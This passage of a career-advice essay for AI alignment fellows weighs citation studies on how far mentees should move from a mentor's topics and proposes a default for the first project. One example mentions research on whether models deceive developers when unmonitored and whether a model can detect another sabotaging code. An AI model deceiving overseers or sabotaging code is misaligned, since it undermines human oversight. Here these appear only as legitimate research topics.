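The main results on moderate distance come only from scientists who stayed in academia. Xing and colleagues included scientists with at least 20 papers, and they required a first paper before 1990 for comparisons of whole careers, so that they could look back over thirty years for everyone. As they acknowledge, they couldn't count mentees who tried to become independent early and then left academia.

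An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 mentees break away from their mentor's topics early and 100 stay close for the first few years. Thirty years later, 20 of those who broke away are still in research, with 2,000 citations each, and 40 of those who stayed close are still in research, with 1,500 each. Breaking away would look better in a study of only the people still in research. But if those who left research had no citations, the average for everyone who started would be 400 for breaking away and 600 for staying close. A new fellowship graduate doesn't know whether they will stay in research, so they need the averages for everyone who started.

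A mentor also has much less time to shape a fellow than a doctoral student. Even fifteen months at MATS is perhaps a quarter of the length of a five-year PhD. Many fellows arrive with other training, so their fellowship mentor may be more like a second or third influence than the single mentor in most of these pairs. If so, a fellow might already be at a moderate distance from the mentor's topics on the first day.

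These measures barely work in such a young field. Identifying a new topic takes ten of the mentee's own papers, which most fellows won't have for years, so a recent graduate who switches completely to a new subject has no new topics by this method. A mentor with a dozen papers may have only one topic and no secondary one. As the earlier careers showed, alignment mentors sometimes change subject within two years, so a mentee who keeps the same subject can still end up working on something very different from the mentor.

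The benefits of independence may also take longer to appear than the field has existed. Ma and colleagues found that for about ten years after graduating, protégés of future prizewinners had weaker records than protégés of similar mentors, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37, but later overtook them. The first MATS fellows finished less than five years ago, so the results of comparing those who stayed with their mentor's agenda and those who left could easily reverse by 2036.

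Most alignment fellows say they want to reduce the danger from AI. Citations are a poor measure of that, because they partly reflect how many other people work on a subject. A paper on a neglected danger may therefore get few citations even if it is more useful than a paper on a popular one. Some useful work, such as an internal test at an AI company or advice to a government, gets none. These studies can help a fellow predict how a choice might affect their academic reputation, but not judge whether the mentor's agenda is worth continuing.

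Finally, success may cause independence instead of the other way round. A scientist with a permanent job and a large grant is freer to start new topics and has students to help with them. Someone on short contracts may have to keep working on whatever the mentor can fund. These differences would produce a link between new topics and citations even if starting new topics didn't help anyone's career.

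### A rule for the first project afterwards

Despite these objections, the studies support some modest conclusions. None suggests that people do best by following a mentor's main subject indefinitely. In most of the data, including data on people at the very start of their careers, breaking completely with a mentor's topics seems to hurt, or at least not help. The biomedical data are probably the most relevant to someone who isn't established yet, and there, people who stayed fairly close to their mentor's topics were more likely to become established.

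A reasonable default for the first project after the fellowship is to keep the methods and contacts and move to a question the mentor has touched on but doesn't mainly work on. The fellow can still use what they learned, the mentor can still judge the work and write a useful reference, and others can more easily see whose idea it was. A fellow on an extension should finish the current paper first.

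Fellows can find such questions by looking for subjects on which the mentor has written only a paper or two, or by asking what the mentor would pursue with a spare year. They can also ask the mentor's collaborators. Working with those collaborators may help too, since people who shared collaborators with their mentors tended to have higher impact in all three sciences, although success also brings people more collaborators.

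Suppose the London software engineer's fellowship project tested whether models deceive their developers when there is no sign of monitoring. A second paper on a slightly harder version of the same test would be low-risk but would add little to her skills. A project on AI law would use little of what she had learned. She might instead use her skill at building tests to study whether one model can detect another sabotaging code, working with someone she met through David Lindner's stream.

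Fellows have no reason to avoid writing the fellowship paper with their mentor. The warnings about joint papers concern people who still wrote heavily with their mentors years later or, in physics, throughout their first five years. One or two joint papers are often a new researcher's best evidence of ability.

Fellows should readily set this default aside when they have a better reason. For most people, a secure job on the mentor's main topic is worth more than an ideal distance from it, and they can branch out later. A fellow who wants to make a bigger move, for instance from experiments to policy, should first try to do a small piece of work with someone in the new area and ask that person for a reference. A fellow who has heard the mentor's best reply and still concludes that the agenda won't make AI safer should leave it, regardless of what the citation evidence from chemistry suggests.
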